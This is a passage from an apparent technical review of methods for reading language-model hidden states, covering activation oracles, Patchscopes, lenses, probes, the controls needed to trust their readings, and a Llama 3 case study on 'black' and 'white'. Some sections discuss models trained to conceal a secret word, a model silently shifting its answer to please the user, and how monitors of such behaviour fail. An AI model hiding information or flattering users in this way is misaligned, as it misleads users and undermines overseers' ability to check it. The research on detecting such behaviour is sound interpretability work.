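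A single hidden state holds much less of the text. The better of two reconstructing models scored 13 on BLEU and tended to recover the form of a sentence but not its details. For example, it turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers based on such reconstructions were right about 31 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the Patchscope under its more generous scoring. That 31 percent is oddly high, given that the reconstructions often got names wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the right answers may not depend on the key words. Some may be right because they are common answers.

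*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses inversion to read hidden states. One model reconstructs the text from a hidden state without seeing any question, so it can't tailor its output to one. Another model answers questions from the reconstruction, so the researcher can see what each answer is based on. However, training the first model to reproduce the input doesn't reward it for reporting anything that the input doesn't contain.

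### When any layer counts

The Patchscope's 38 percent depends on a rule that favors it. Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of inserting each hidden state at all 32 layers of the reader in turn and counting the question as correct if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. They also report results for a single pair of layers, with the hidden state taken from layer 15 and inserted at the first layer. They give these results in two places, with slightly different values:

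| Task | Any insertion layer | One pair of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Food's country | 0.21 | 0.09–0.11 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.16–0.22 |
| Product's company | 0.32 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.04–0.06 |

On currencies, accuracy falls from 0.31 to about 0.1. Some of the difference could come from an unlucky choice of layers, since another pair might do better than this one. But repeated attempts raise the score even when the reader is guessing. If each of $n$ attempts has an independent chance $p$ of containing the right word, the chance that at least one does is

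$$P(\text{at least one correct}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each of 32 independent attempts has a 2 percent chance of succeeding, the score is 48 percent. Neighboring insertion layers often give similar outputs, so real attempts aren't independent and the inflation is smaller. The inflation is largest where there are few plausible answers, as with sports.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of guessing by asking a text-only model about invented people whose favorite things can't be inferred from their names. They asked each question 32 times with different random seeds and counted it as correct if any answer was right. The model scored 19 percent on both favorite sports and favorite board games, while the Patchscope scored 24 and 27 percent under the same rule. Both scored at or near zero on food and drink. Guessing without hidden states therefore achieves most of the Patchscope's apparent success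 on these people.

The scores also vary between runs. When Li and colleagues ran the same Patchscope experiment one input at a time instead of spreading it across processors, its average on the six attribute tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.49. That is still below the text-only score of 0.64, but changing only the order of computation moved the average by 0.11, which is more than many of the differences researchers want to interpret.

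### When the reader and the subject model know different facts

To separate the reader's knowledge from the subject model's, Li and colleagues gave the subject model facts that the reader lacked. They invented 72 people, each with a country and five favorites (a food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game), and fine-tuned the subject model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They then prompted the subject model with "My name is" followed by a name, and the reader had to give that person's country and favorites from the hidden states.

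There were three versions of the facts. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes, and the same man comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, everything is made up, including the names: Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. These are the accuracies for the country of origin on Llama:

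| Facts the subject model learned | Text only | Patchscope | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trained reader was twice as accurate as the text-only model on the first version, but the shuffled version shows that it was not reading the facts from the hidden states. When the subject model had learned the shuffled facts, only 3 percent of the reader's answers matched them. Li and colleagues then scored the same answers against the original facts, and 94 percent matched. The reader had recovered the name "Mohammad Aziz" from the hidden states and guessed Pakistan, although the subject model had learned France.

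The zeros for the made-up facts are harder to interpret. The subject model had learned these facts, since it completed sentences about people's countries with 86 percent accuracy and scored between 50 and 92 percent on the other attributes. But a sentence such as "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't require the person's country, and the model may retrieve it only when it is needed. In that case, the hidden states didn't contain the country for the reader to find. The reader had also never seen the word "Veloria" in training, so it hadn't learned to connect any vector with it.

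In a follow-up, Li and colleagues enlarged the made-up world to 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained the reader on 160 of them. Only the subject model had learned about the other 40. On those 40, the trained reader averaged 24 percent accuracy and the Patchscope 35 percent. A probe on the same hidden states averaged 25 percent, not far above guessing among ten answers, so the hidden states may have contained little about these people.

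They then reversed the roles, so that the reader had the facts about the made-up world and the subject model didn't. A reader that reported only the subject model's knowledge should have scored close to zero. The trained reader averaged 27 percent and the Patchscope 37 percent, about the same as in the first test. The two tests aren't fully comparable, since the second used names that were familiar to the reader, but the result is still strong evidence that a reader can attribute its own knowledge to a model that lacks it.

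Li and colleagues tested early layers by using a Patchscope on layers 1 to 10 of Llama to get descriptions of people whose facts had been shuffled. An ordinary reader got 2 to 3 percent right when the subject model had learned the shuffled facts, and 1 to 3 percent when it hadn't. When both models had learned them, accuracy was between 19 and 35 percent. With an ordinary reader, then, teaching the subject model the facts made no visible difference at these depths. The test didn't pair a reader that had learned the facts with a subject model that hadn't, so it doesn't show whether the subject model contributed to the higher accuracy.

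In another test, the text left out the person's name. The subject model read a list of the person's tastes that ended in "Their name is", and the reader had to supply the name. When both models had learned the shuffled facts, the reader gave the full name 15 to 19 percent of the time at layers 20 to 31. A reader that had learned only the original facts never gave the full name, but at layer 31 it got part of it right 14 percent of the time. Li and colleagues explain that the subject model was already about to write the first name, and the reader, which shares most of its weights, only had to finish the computation. They suggest using the logit lens for this purpose instead.

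All of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were mostly question answering. Li and colleagues don't claim that larger models would give the same results. They also say that readers may still yield real insights if the tests control for where the knowledge comes from.

### When recovering the input is enough

A reader that only recovers the input is enough for some purposes, such as studying what the model has done with an ambiguous word and its context by a given layer and position. If a reader that receives only the hidden state at "black" can tell a sentence about a census from one about paint at layer 6 but not at layer 3, information about the context must have reached that position between those layers. The sense of the word is clear from the text, but the text doesn't show at which layer that sense becomes readable at that position.

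This reply supports a claim about what information a hidden state contains, but not the stronger claim about how the model interpreted the word. Attention could have copied information about "voters" to the position of "black" before any layer combined the two into a racial sense. The reader has many layers of its own, so it could combine them itself and report "race" at a layer where the subject model had not yet settled on a meaning. This is a realistic concern because the reconstructions from single hidden states show that one vector can hold the outline of the surrounding sentence.

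The argument changes when the text is ambiguous, as in the word-pairing prompt with "walkman, grenade". The sense the model adopts isn't in the text, so a correct report of it would be privileged information. But a reader with the same weights as the subject model may reconstruct the text and then resolve the ambiguity the same way. Its answer would be right without having come from the subject model's own interpretation. The Llama 3 study of race has the same problem.

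Li and colleagues propose a test using inputs to which the reader and the subject model give different answers. If the reader changes its answer when given the subject model's hidden states, it's probably reporting something about that model. A base model and its aligned version could provide such inputs. If the same reader is used on both models with the same text, any difference between its readings must come from the hidden states. But such a difference may not mean that the two models interpreted "black" differently, because alignment training may have moved the vectors into coordinates that the reader decodes less well. Testing the reader on each model separately, with sentences where the word's sense is clear, would show whether it works equally well on both.

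### Facts that the text doesn't contain

Some trained readers do recover facts that aren't in the text. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained named a secret word that the subject model had learned to conceal, and Torrielli and colleagues point out that inversion can't explain this. The text near the hidden states never contains the word, so reconstructing that text could only lead to a wrong answer. All four oracles did better than the 5 percent accuracy expected from guessing at random among the 20 candidates.

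*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an even clearer case. It applies a reader trained on one base model to three fine-tuned copies of that model, each with a different secret word. All three copies process the same text, and the same reader gives a different answer for each, so the difference must come from the hidden states.

Karvonen and colleagues' test with invented people is less decisive. They shuffled the facts so that guessing from names wouldn't help, and their oracles still did better than an untrained reader. But training also teaches a reader to answer briefly and to choose likely foods and sports, which could explain part of the difference. A better comparison would give the same oracle hidden states for the same names from the original model, which never learned the facts. The subject models' knowledge also depended on how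 the question was asked. They answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50. For some models, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the subject model itself.

Results are much weaker when the unstated fact concerns what the model is currently doing. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests by Jakkli and colleagues in which a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. For example, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and another gave only its floor area. The researchers found 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in the model's reasoning on either version. They gave the oracle each fragment's hidden states from both versions. The oracle classified the two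 versions the same way in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information. It also reported that something was missing in 59 percent of the complete problems.

Two other tests from the same work support the same conclusion. In one, the oracle had to predict the result of a calculation before the model wrote it. It kept answering "10" and "12", even for a problem whose answer was -8369. In the other, the oracle had to distinguish honest cases from ones where the model had changed its answer to match the user's preference without saying so in its reasoning. The oracle scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe scored 0.77, but that is probably too high because it was tested on its own training data.

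When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the model's hidden states, the oracle did detect it before the change was visible in the model's writing. This is also privileged information, but it's close to what the oracle learned in training, which included assistants instructed to talk like pirates. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of this work, concludes that the released oracles do best near their training data and that their limitations look fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries one fix, training on questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text but plausibly answerable from the hidden states.

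Trained readers can convey privileged information, mostly about facts or behaviors that researchers deliberately put into the subject model. Much of the evidence for this comes from the middle layers. It doesn't apply to untrained methods such as SelfIE, or to layer 5 hidden states whose content nobody deliberately added.

### Controls for a sound reading

No single check covers all the ways in which a reading can go wrong. A researcher who wants to claim that a hidden state at "black" carries the racial sense, and that the model uses it, needs several:

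| Control | What the researcher does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Gives the reader the text and question without a hidden state | The answer follows from the text |
| Unmodified placeholder | Runs the interpretation prompt with nothing inserted | The prompt or the reader's training produces the answer |
| Random or mismatched hidden state | Inserts a random vector or a hidden state from unrelated text | Almost any vector produces the answer |
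| Second reader | Reads the same hidden state with another model or a separately trained reader | The answer is peculiar to one reader |
| Fixed layers | Chooses source and insertion layers in advance, on clear examples | The answer is the luckiest of many attempts |
| Blind labeling | Has someone score the descriptions without knowing their sources | The scorer's expectations supply the match |
| Intervention on the subject model | Changes the hidden state during the original task and observes the answer | The information is present but has no effect |

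The text-only baseline's score depends on how much text it includes. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles why a reasoning model was about to abandon its current approach. A language model that saw only the few tokens whose hidden states the oracle received got none of 181 cases right. When it also saw the user's prompt, it got 51 right. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. For a hidden state at "black", the baseline should include all the text up to that word, because attention could have carried information from any of it into the hidden state.

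Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle built from Alibaba's Qwen3 about political topics that the subject model avoids, such as Tiananmen. Its answers sometimes revealed more without hidden states than with them. Training the oracle to answer questions had apparently loosened its own censorship, so its answers couldn't show what the subject model was withholding. The conference version recommends that all future tests of oracles include running the prompt without a hidden state.

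A mismatched hidden state is a stricter control than an empty placeholder because it is the kind of vector the reader is meant to receive. In their work on multi-token concepts, Gong and colleagues keep the list of candidate answers fixed and swap the hidden states to see whether the ranking changes with them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a related control. It combines the hidden states of three words in an analogy into a vector that should represent the fourth, and a reader describes that vector. It then separately examines the analogies where the reader never mentioned the fourth word when given only the third word's hidden state. For "black", the best mismatched hidden state comes from the same word in a sentence that uses its other sense, because this keeps the word's identity constant.

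Disagreement between two readers is difficult to interpret. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, its accuracy on currencies was zero, compared with 79 percent for Llama reading itself. Given the hidden states of a sentence about paella and the Balearic Islands, Ministral named Japan as the country of origin. Li and colleagues say inadequate training may be the cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model has an advantage on its own hidden states because its layers already use the same coordinates, and that this doesn't amount to introspection. Using two separately trained copies of the subject model as readers avoids the problem of coordinates, though both share the subject's knowledge. Comparing them can also expose blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva found concepts that a fine-tuned oracle confidently missed but an ordinary oracle still recovered.

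The wording of the interpretation prompt, like the choice of layers, should be set in advance. On one of the attribute tasks, Li and colleagues saw accuracy fall by as much as 60 percent when they replaced the prompt with one of similar meaning. Prompts that suggest an answer are a worse problem. When the prompt about New Zealand's coin included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the trained reader generated a reply that it was "indeed the Shekel". A question that mentions only "race" could have a similar effect, so it should include both senses, in varying order.

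Blind labeling is a useful test only if the alternatives are similar. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether descriptions of hidden states can be used to tell a true account from a false one. The descriptions identified the true account in all 320 comparisons when the false one belonged to a different conversation, but only 56 to 64 percent of the time when the false one was a fluent version of the true account with one, two or four claims changed. Training may make this problem worse, since Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that standard autoencoder training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also adds more unsupported details. A scorer matching descriptions to sentences about elections or paint could succeed from the topic alone. Sentences on the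 same topic that use "black" in different senses would be a harder and more relevant test.

An intervention on the subject model is the only control in the table that tests whether the information affects the model's behavior, but it doesn't prove that the description is correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses a description of a model as believing that someone is testing it. Changing the hidden state may change the behavior as expected, but the same could happen if the hidden state recorded only that the prompt looks artificial or has the format of a benchmark. Replacing a hidden state from a census sentence with one from a paint sentence has the same weakness, since it changes the topic along with the sense of "black".

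## What early layers contain and when a concept becomes readable

Even with these controls, a reading describes only one layer, and hidden states change quickly near the start of a model. The input embedding identifies a single token. Over the next several layers, the model joins the pieces of split words, adds information from neighboring words and determines which person, place or sense is meant. Several methods can track these steps, but they often give different answers for the layer at which a concept first appears.

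### Joining the pieces of a word

Tokenizers often split words at places unrelated to meaning. Llama 2 7B's tokenizer breaks "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024). No piece means "north" or "east", so the model has to assemble the word from these pieces, which researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

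Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how a model assembles a word from its pieces. They took words that have a token of their own and forced the model to read them in two pieces. In the second-to-last layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word. The pieces "po" and "or" gave a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" and "or" gave only 0.48 with "error". They then patched parts of the successful "poor" run into the failed "error" run. Since the last piece is "or" in both runs, any difference at that position must come from the first piece.

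In Llama 2 7B, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since Busigin and Pinter number layers from 0) closed 53 percent of the gap between the two runs, more than patching any other single component. For pairs that share the first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch closed 1 percent of the gap, and patching the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53 percent. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

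Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble. For two-token words, the hidden state after layer 2 was enough to close 80 percent of the gap, while six-token words needed the hidden state after layer 6. Across twelve models, assembly took 1 to 5 layers in those with rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 in those that learn a separate vector for each position. Llama 3 uses rotary encoding, so it probably assembles words by about layer 5. But Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes rare words and most names, and the model may assemble those differently.

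"Token Erasure" offers indirect evidence about how models represent multi-token words and names. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last position of such a word or name loses information about its individual tokens in the early layers. "Token Erasure" interprets this loss as a trace of the model forming a unit. A probe for the token "astern" in "northeastern" could therefore become less accurate while the model's representation of the whole word improves. There may also be no single layer at which a word is complete, since "From Tokens to Words" (2024) suggests that a model can store and retrieve the same word at more than one layer.

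The word "black" is a single token, so the model doesn't have to assemble it from pieces, but it still has to add information from neighboring words, and it seems to do that a little later. When Busigin and Pinter applied their attention patch to ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure. They also trained a probe on isolated words to predict whether the assembly would succeed. At layer 2, the probe worked nearly as well on words inside sentences, but its accuracy dropped in deeper layers, where more context had accumulated.

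### From a name to a person

A name can remain ambiguous after the model has joined its pieces. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a Patchscope to follow how Vicuna 13B identifies who or what a name refers to. They chose the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and gave the model each name on its own. They took the hidden state at the name's last token after each of the first 10 layers and inserted it, at the same layer, into the prompt that starts with a description of Syria. The model then continued the prompt with a description of the hidden state.

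For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last token is "Wales", and the descriptions took in more of the name with depth:

| Layer | Description | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | A title |
| 5 | A title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | A title |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles | Diana |

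Other names follow the same pattern, with the nearest words affecting the result first. In Pythia 12B, decoding "Alexander the Great" produced Great Britain at layer 1, the financial crash of 1929 at layers 2 and 3, Wall Street at layer 4 and Alexander at layer 5.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured this over all 400 names by comparing the descriptions with short ones from Wikipedia. They used ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share. The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare names scored much lower than popular ones, but the model may be unable to identify them at any layer, so their lower scores don't show that it needs more layers to identify them.

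Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the scores may fall after layer 6 because of placeholder contamination, the problem that turned "Paris Hilton" into a variable from layer 7 onward. If so, the lower scores give no reason to think that the hidden states lost information. Such a loss would be odd, since Vicuna had already identified Diana at layer 6. One test would be to insert the states from all ten layers at the first layer. If the scores still fell, contamination couldn't be the main cause.

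The rise can also be interpreted in more than one way, because the 34 layers after an insertion at layer 6 could combine "Diana" and "Princess" into a person. The experiment shows that by layer 6 enough of the name had reached the last position for the model to identify Diana from that position alone, but in the original run the model may have identified her in a later layer.

### Frequent words in early lens readings

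Lenses give a very different picture of the same layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama 3 8B, as they continued Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the lens's top token was among the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions. About 80 percent of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers produce common tokens as statistical guesses, which later layers refine as more context becomes available.

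On the same models, the logit lens gave nearly the opposite result, with top words in early layers that mostly came from outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure to decode early layers, and they're probably right to distrust it. But the tuned lens's advantage in early layers can come almost entirely from its constant, as it did in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A constant alone can make a lens return common words, which is the best a lens could do with no information about the text.

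Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for bias. The first compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average at the model's output, and the two matched closely. But training pushes the lens to match those averages, which it can do without using the hidden state. For the second check, they retrained the lens on Pythia 6.9B with the influence of "the" on the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top word in early layers. This makes it less likely that the result comes from the extra weight that common words get in training. The constant could still explain it, though, because a constant that favors other common words could also raise "the" if their rows in the output projection are similar.

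They also argue that a bias from training would appear at every layer, since each layer's translator has the same training objective. However, the constant matters most where the hidden state contains the least information about the next word, so an artifact of this kind would also fade with depth. Running the lens without its constant, or on a vector of zeros, would test this more directly.

Whichever explanation is right, a reading of "the" at layer 3 shows only that the lens recovered little about the next word, and the hidden state may still contain a good deal about the current one. A word's frequency also affects when it appears. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first reached the top of the lens's list at about layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. If "race" first ranks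 highly at layer 20, the reason may be that it is a noun.

### When context settles the sense of a word

The input embedding of "black" probably contains information about both the race and the color, so a probe that distinguishes "black" from "chair" might detect race before the first layer. But no probe or other method can do better than chance at distinguishing "black" in a census from "black" in a paint catalog at that point, because the vector is the same in both cases. For an ambiguous word, the useful question is therefore at which layer the context begins to make a difference.

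For some of the names Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested, the decoded description changes to the correct sense within the first few layers. In Pythia 12B, the hidden state at the end of "George Washington" was decoded as the American capital at layers 1 and 2 and as the president from layer 3. In Vicuna, "James Bond" was first decoded as a unit of measurement, then as the secret agent at layer 2. The early descriptions don't show that the other sense was missing, because each one gives only one sense. These are also easy cases, because the word that settles the sense comes immediately before the ambiguous one.

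Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied ordinary words such as "bank" and "mouse" in three generative models. They put each word into two sentences that call for different senses and measured how far apart its two hidden states were at every layer. The measure is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. These are typical distances for words with unrelated senses (means for GPT-2, medians for the others):

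| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the hidden states for different senses are farthest apart in the middle layers. They move closer together in later layers, even though the model's next-word predictions differ most there. A researcher who compared only late layers could wrongly conclude that the model barely distinguishes the senses, so *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) reports measurements at every layer. In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the separation appears within the first quarter of the layers.

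But hidden states can be far apart for reasons other than a difference in sense. One of the sentences is "The bank of the river was muddy". These models can't look ahead, so the hidden state at "bank" depends only on "The bank", not on the later mention of a river. The other sentence, "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", has different words before "bank", and that alone can separate the two hidden states. Scott and colleagues did compare these distances with distances for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In early layers, the median distance was 0.48 for ambiguous words and 0.11 for reordered ones. However, the reordered sentences also keep the same topic and nearly the same words. A better control would be two sentences on different topics that use "bank" in the same sense.

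Scott and colleagues also swapped hidden states between sentences. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of the model's top ten predictions that matched the source sentence was about 30 percent after a swap in early layers, 75 percent in middle layers and 95 percent in late ones. They chose pairs with less than 40 percent overlap without any swap, so the early swaps may have done almost nothing. The early states could still contain the word's sense, because later layers can use the context again to restore the original meaning. The late result isn't strong evidence about senses either, because a late swap at the position where the model makes its prediction replaces nearly everything that determines the prediction. One example pair, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is identical up to "bank", so swapping the hidden states at that word would change nothing at any layer.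 The effects must come from other pairs or from another position.

In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) put the clue before the ambiguous word to avoid the problem of word order. Their prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a 42-layer model, contain a sentence such as "I am holding a fishing rod", then "I see a bank", then a question about whether the bank is a geographical feature or a financial institution. They read the hidden state at "bank" with a version of SelfIE, which prompts the model to describe what the word refers to, and used another language model to classify the descriptions by sense. When they added unrelated sentences to the prompt, the correct sense appeared at later layers. It appeared less often overall when the model then answered the question incorrectly.

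The comparison between text with and without the extra sentences is more reliable than the exact layers at which a sense was found. Lepori and colleagues counted a sense as found if any description up to that layer was correct, so the score could only rise with depth, and lucky guesses inflate it. They scored both kinds of text the same way, so the scoring can't easily explain the delay between them.

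A hidden state also still carries the word's form after the model has had a chance to use context. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18 to 32 percent of the active sparse autoencoder features at each layer of GPT-2 don't distinguish between a word's senses. One feature at layer 8 responds about equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". A reader that picks up such a feature at "black" would identify the word but not its meaning in that sentence.

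### Why the onset depends on the method

Probes tend to detect simple concepts in earlier layers than complex ones. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) found this pattern by training probes on every layer of models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using factual, emotional and inferential tasks. The pattern fits the idea that a model builds complex concepts out of simple ones. But some concepts may be readable early only because particular words indicate them.

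*What are They Thinking?* (2026) shows how much the choice of tokens can affect when a concept first becomes readable. It tested probes for four concepts, including ambition, in Llama 3 8B. On the final token's input embedding, accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, but it was well above that after the first layer and every later one. On the average of all the input embeddings, accuracy was already 87 percent before any layer had run.

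Two measures can also disagree on the same model and layers. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for about 175 concepts in four models. Detection of concepts specified in advance stayed far above chance at every layer. The number of concepts that a procedure could discover without labels was high near the input, lowest between 22 and 33 percent of the model's depth, and higher again later. In Llama 3 8B, that low point would fall at about layers 7 to 11. The concepts are still present in those layers, though someone who saw only the discovery counts might conclude that they disappear.

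Suppose the hidden state at "black" after layer 4 is (1, 1) in a sentence about voters and (1, 0) in one about paint. The first number identifies the word, and the second is 1 if people have been mentioned. The model combines the two into a racial sense only at layer 9. A probe trained on these sentences could tell them apart perfectly at layer 4 from the second number alone. SelfIE might also report the racial sense at layer 4, because the model that interprets the hidden state can combine the numbers in its own layers. A lens might return "race" only at layer 20, or never, because "race" is unlikely to be the next word, so none of these methods would show that the racial sense forms at layer 9.

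The errors can go in either direction:

| Method | Why a concept may appear too early | Why it may appear too late |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | It uses clues that the model hasn't yet combined | The concept isn't yet linearly readable |
| Tuned lens | The translator adds what later layers usually compute | The model isn't about to write the word |
| SelfIE or Patchscope | The reader's layers finish the work | The placeholder or the vector's scale spoils the description |

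The Jacobian lens would also tend to give a late onset, because its readings were mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. A method that works on some models can also give the wrong layer on another. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to estimate when a model answering a multiple-choice question stops gathering the possible answers and starts choosing between them. The estimate matched activation patching results on three models but came too late on Llama 3 8B. On a task where the only options were "positive" and "negative", the lens kept ranking "neutral" highly, so the model never appeared to have finished gathering the possible answers.

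Knowing the exact layer where a word's sense forms still wouldn't show when the model uses it. In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, the positions after "bank" attended to it most in the middle layers. Blocking attention to the clue about fishing reduced accuracy only when applied in roughly the first half of the layers, and a logit lens on the prompt's last token could tell correct from incorrect answers from about layer 20. A sense that becomes clear at "bank" after about layer 20 comes too late to affect the answer. One that is clear at layer 3 may have no effect until other positions attend to "bank" several layers later.

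Lepori and colleagues tested this by taking the hidden state at "bank" from a later layer and inserting it at an earlier one in the same prompt. Accuracy rose, and by about as much when they held the inserted vector fixed through the layers in between, so extra processing doesn't explain the gain. They counted a success if any pair of layers worked, which inflates the result. But adding random noise, with many attempts per question, helped only slightly. In at least some of the failures, then, the model had computed the right sense of "bank" too late to use it. Layer curves for race and color also leave this question of timing open, because they show where a reader can recover each sense of "black" but not where the rest of the model uses it.

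## Reading race and color in Llama 3

Sun and colleagues used two methods, a Patchscope with a fixed choice of answers and SelfIE, to decode how Llama 3 represents the words "black" and "white". They wanted to explain why the aligned 70B model rejects racial stereotypes that a prompt states outright but reproduces them when it pairs words. They hypothesized that alignment makes the model treat an ambiguous "black" as a color rather than a race, so the safety behavior it learned in alignment training isn't activated and it gives the stereotyped answer.

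### What the models answered

The study's 9,232 prompts come in implicit and explicit versions. The implicit ones are word-pairing tasks, such as the one with "walkman, grenade". In the explicit version of that prompt, the model rates from 1 to 5 how much it agrees that "white is more related to grenade whereas black is more related to walkman". This statement reverses the stereotype, but others follow it. Other prompts replace the weapons with unpleasant adjectives or words for guilt.

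Sun and colleagues matched the explicit and implicit versions in each pair for length, word order and content, and varied the wording and word order between pairs. The match is imperfect because one explicit version uses "white people" and "black people" where its implicit counterpart has only "white" and "black". The explicit version is therefore unambiguous as well as more direct.

They also made two sets of less ambiguous prompts. One set begins with "Consider black and white purely as colors." The other replaces "black" and "white" with first names, such as DeShawn and Jake, that Americans associate with Black or white people.

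The bias level is the percentage of answers that link "black", or a name associated with Black people, to the negative word. An unbiased model should score about 0 percent on explicit prompts, because it can reject the statement, and about 50 percent on implicit ones, because it has to pair the words one way or the other. In the 70B model, alignment cut explicit bias from 49.6 to 8.13 percent but raised implicit bias from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

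The aligned model did almost the same when prompted to treat the words as colors, with a bias level of 93.6 percent. When names indicated race, the level fell to 38.5 percent. This is below 50, so the model leaned somewhat against the stereotype.

These results fit the hypothesis, since the aligned model answers the ambiguous prompts the same way it answers the ones about color. The model pairs "black" with the negative word even when the prompt says that "black" is a color, so associations with the color may be enough to produce the pattern. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, so the 91.4 percent doesn't show that ideas about race produced the answers.

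### The race-blind score

For the first readout, Sun and colleagues ran the word-pairing prompts on the base and aligned 8B models and saved the hidden states at "black" and "white" after every layer. They then asked the same model, "What does something refer to? Choose one: race or color", and replaced the hidden state at "something" with a saved one. They chose the word "something" because it gave the most even starting probabilities for the two answers. They inserted the saved states at layer 2 because insertions at deeper layers barely changed the probabilities.

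For each of the $L = 32$ source layers, they measured how much the insertion changed the probability of "race", then averaged:

$$\Delta P_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( P^{\ell}_{\text{patched}}(\text{race}) - P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{race}) \right)$$

They did the same for "color". The race-blind score is the difference:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \Delta P_{\text{color}} - \Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

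A positive score means that the hidden states push the answer toward "color", and a negative score means that they push it toward "race". Suppose that both answers start at 0.500, and that the insertions change the averages to 0.594 for "color" and 0.406 for "race". The changes are 0.094 and -0.094, so the score is 0.188. These probabilities are invented, but 0.188 is the aligned model's actual score for "black" and "white" in the ambiguous implicit prompts. These are all the scores:

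| Model and prompts | "Black" and "white" | "Black" and "white", purely as colors | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, implicit | 0.188 | 0.189 | -0.345 |
| Aligned, explicit | 0.005 | 0.096 | -0.334 |
| Base, implicit | -0.022 | -0.022 | -0.038 |
| Base, explicit | -0.051 | -0.030 | -0.042 |

In the aligned model, hidden states from ambiguous implicit prompts score almost the same as those from prompts that specify colors. Hidden states taken at names push the answer strongly toward "race". Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model mainly represents the ambiguous words as colors, although it can represent race when the context is clear.

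The explicit prompts contain the same two words, but the aligned model's score drops from 0.188 to 0.005, so the readout must respond to something besides the identity of the word. However, a score of 0.005 is only about midway between color and race. If the aligned model avoids explicit bias because it recognizes "black" as a race, the score should be clearly negative.

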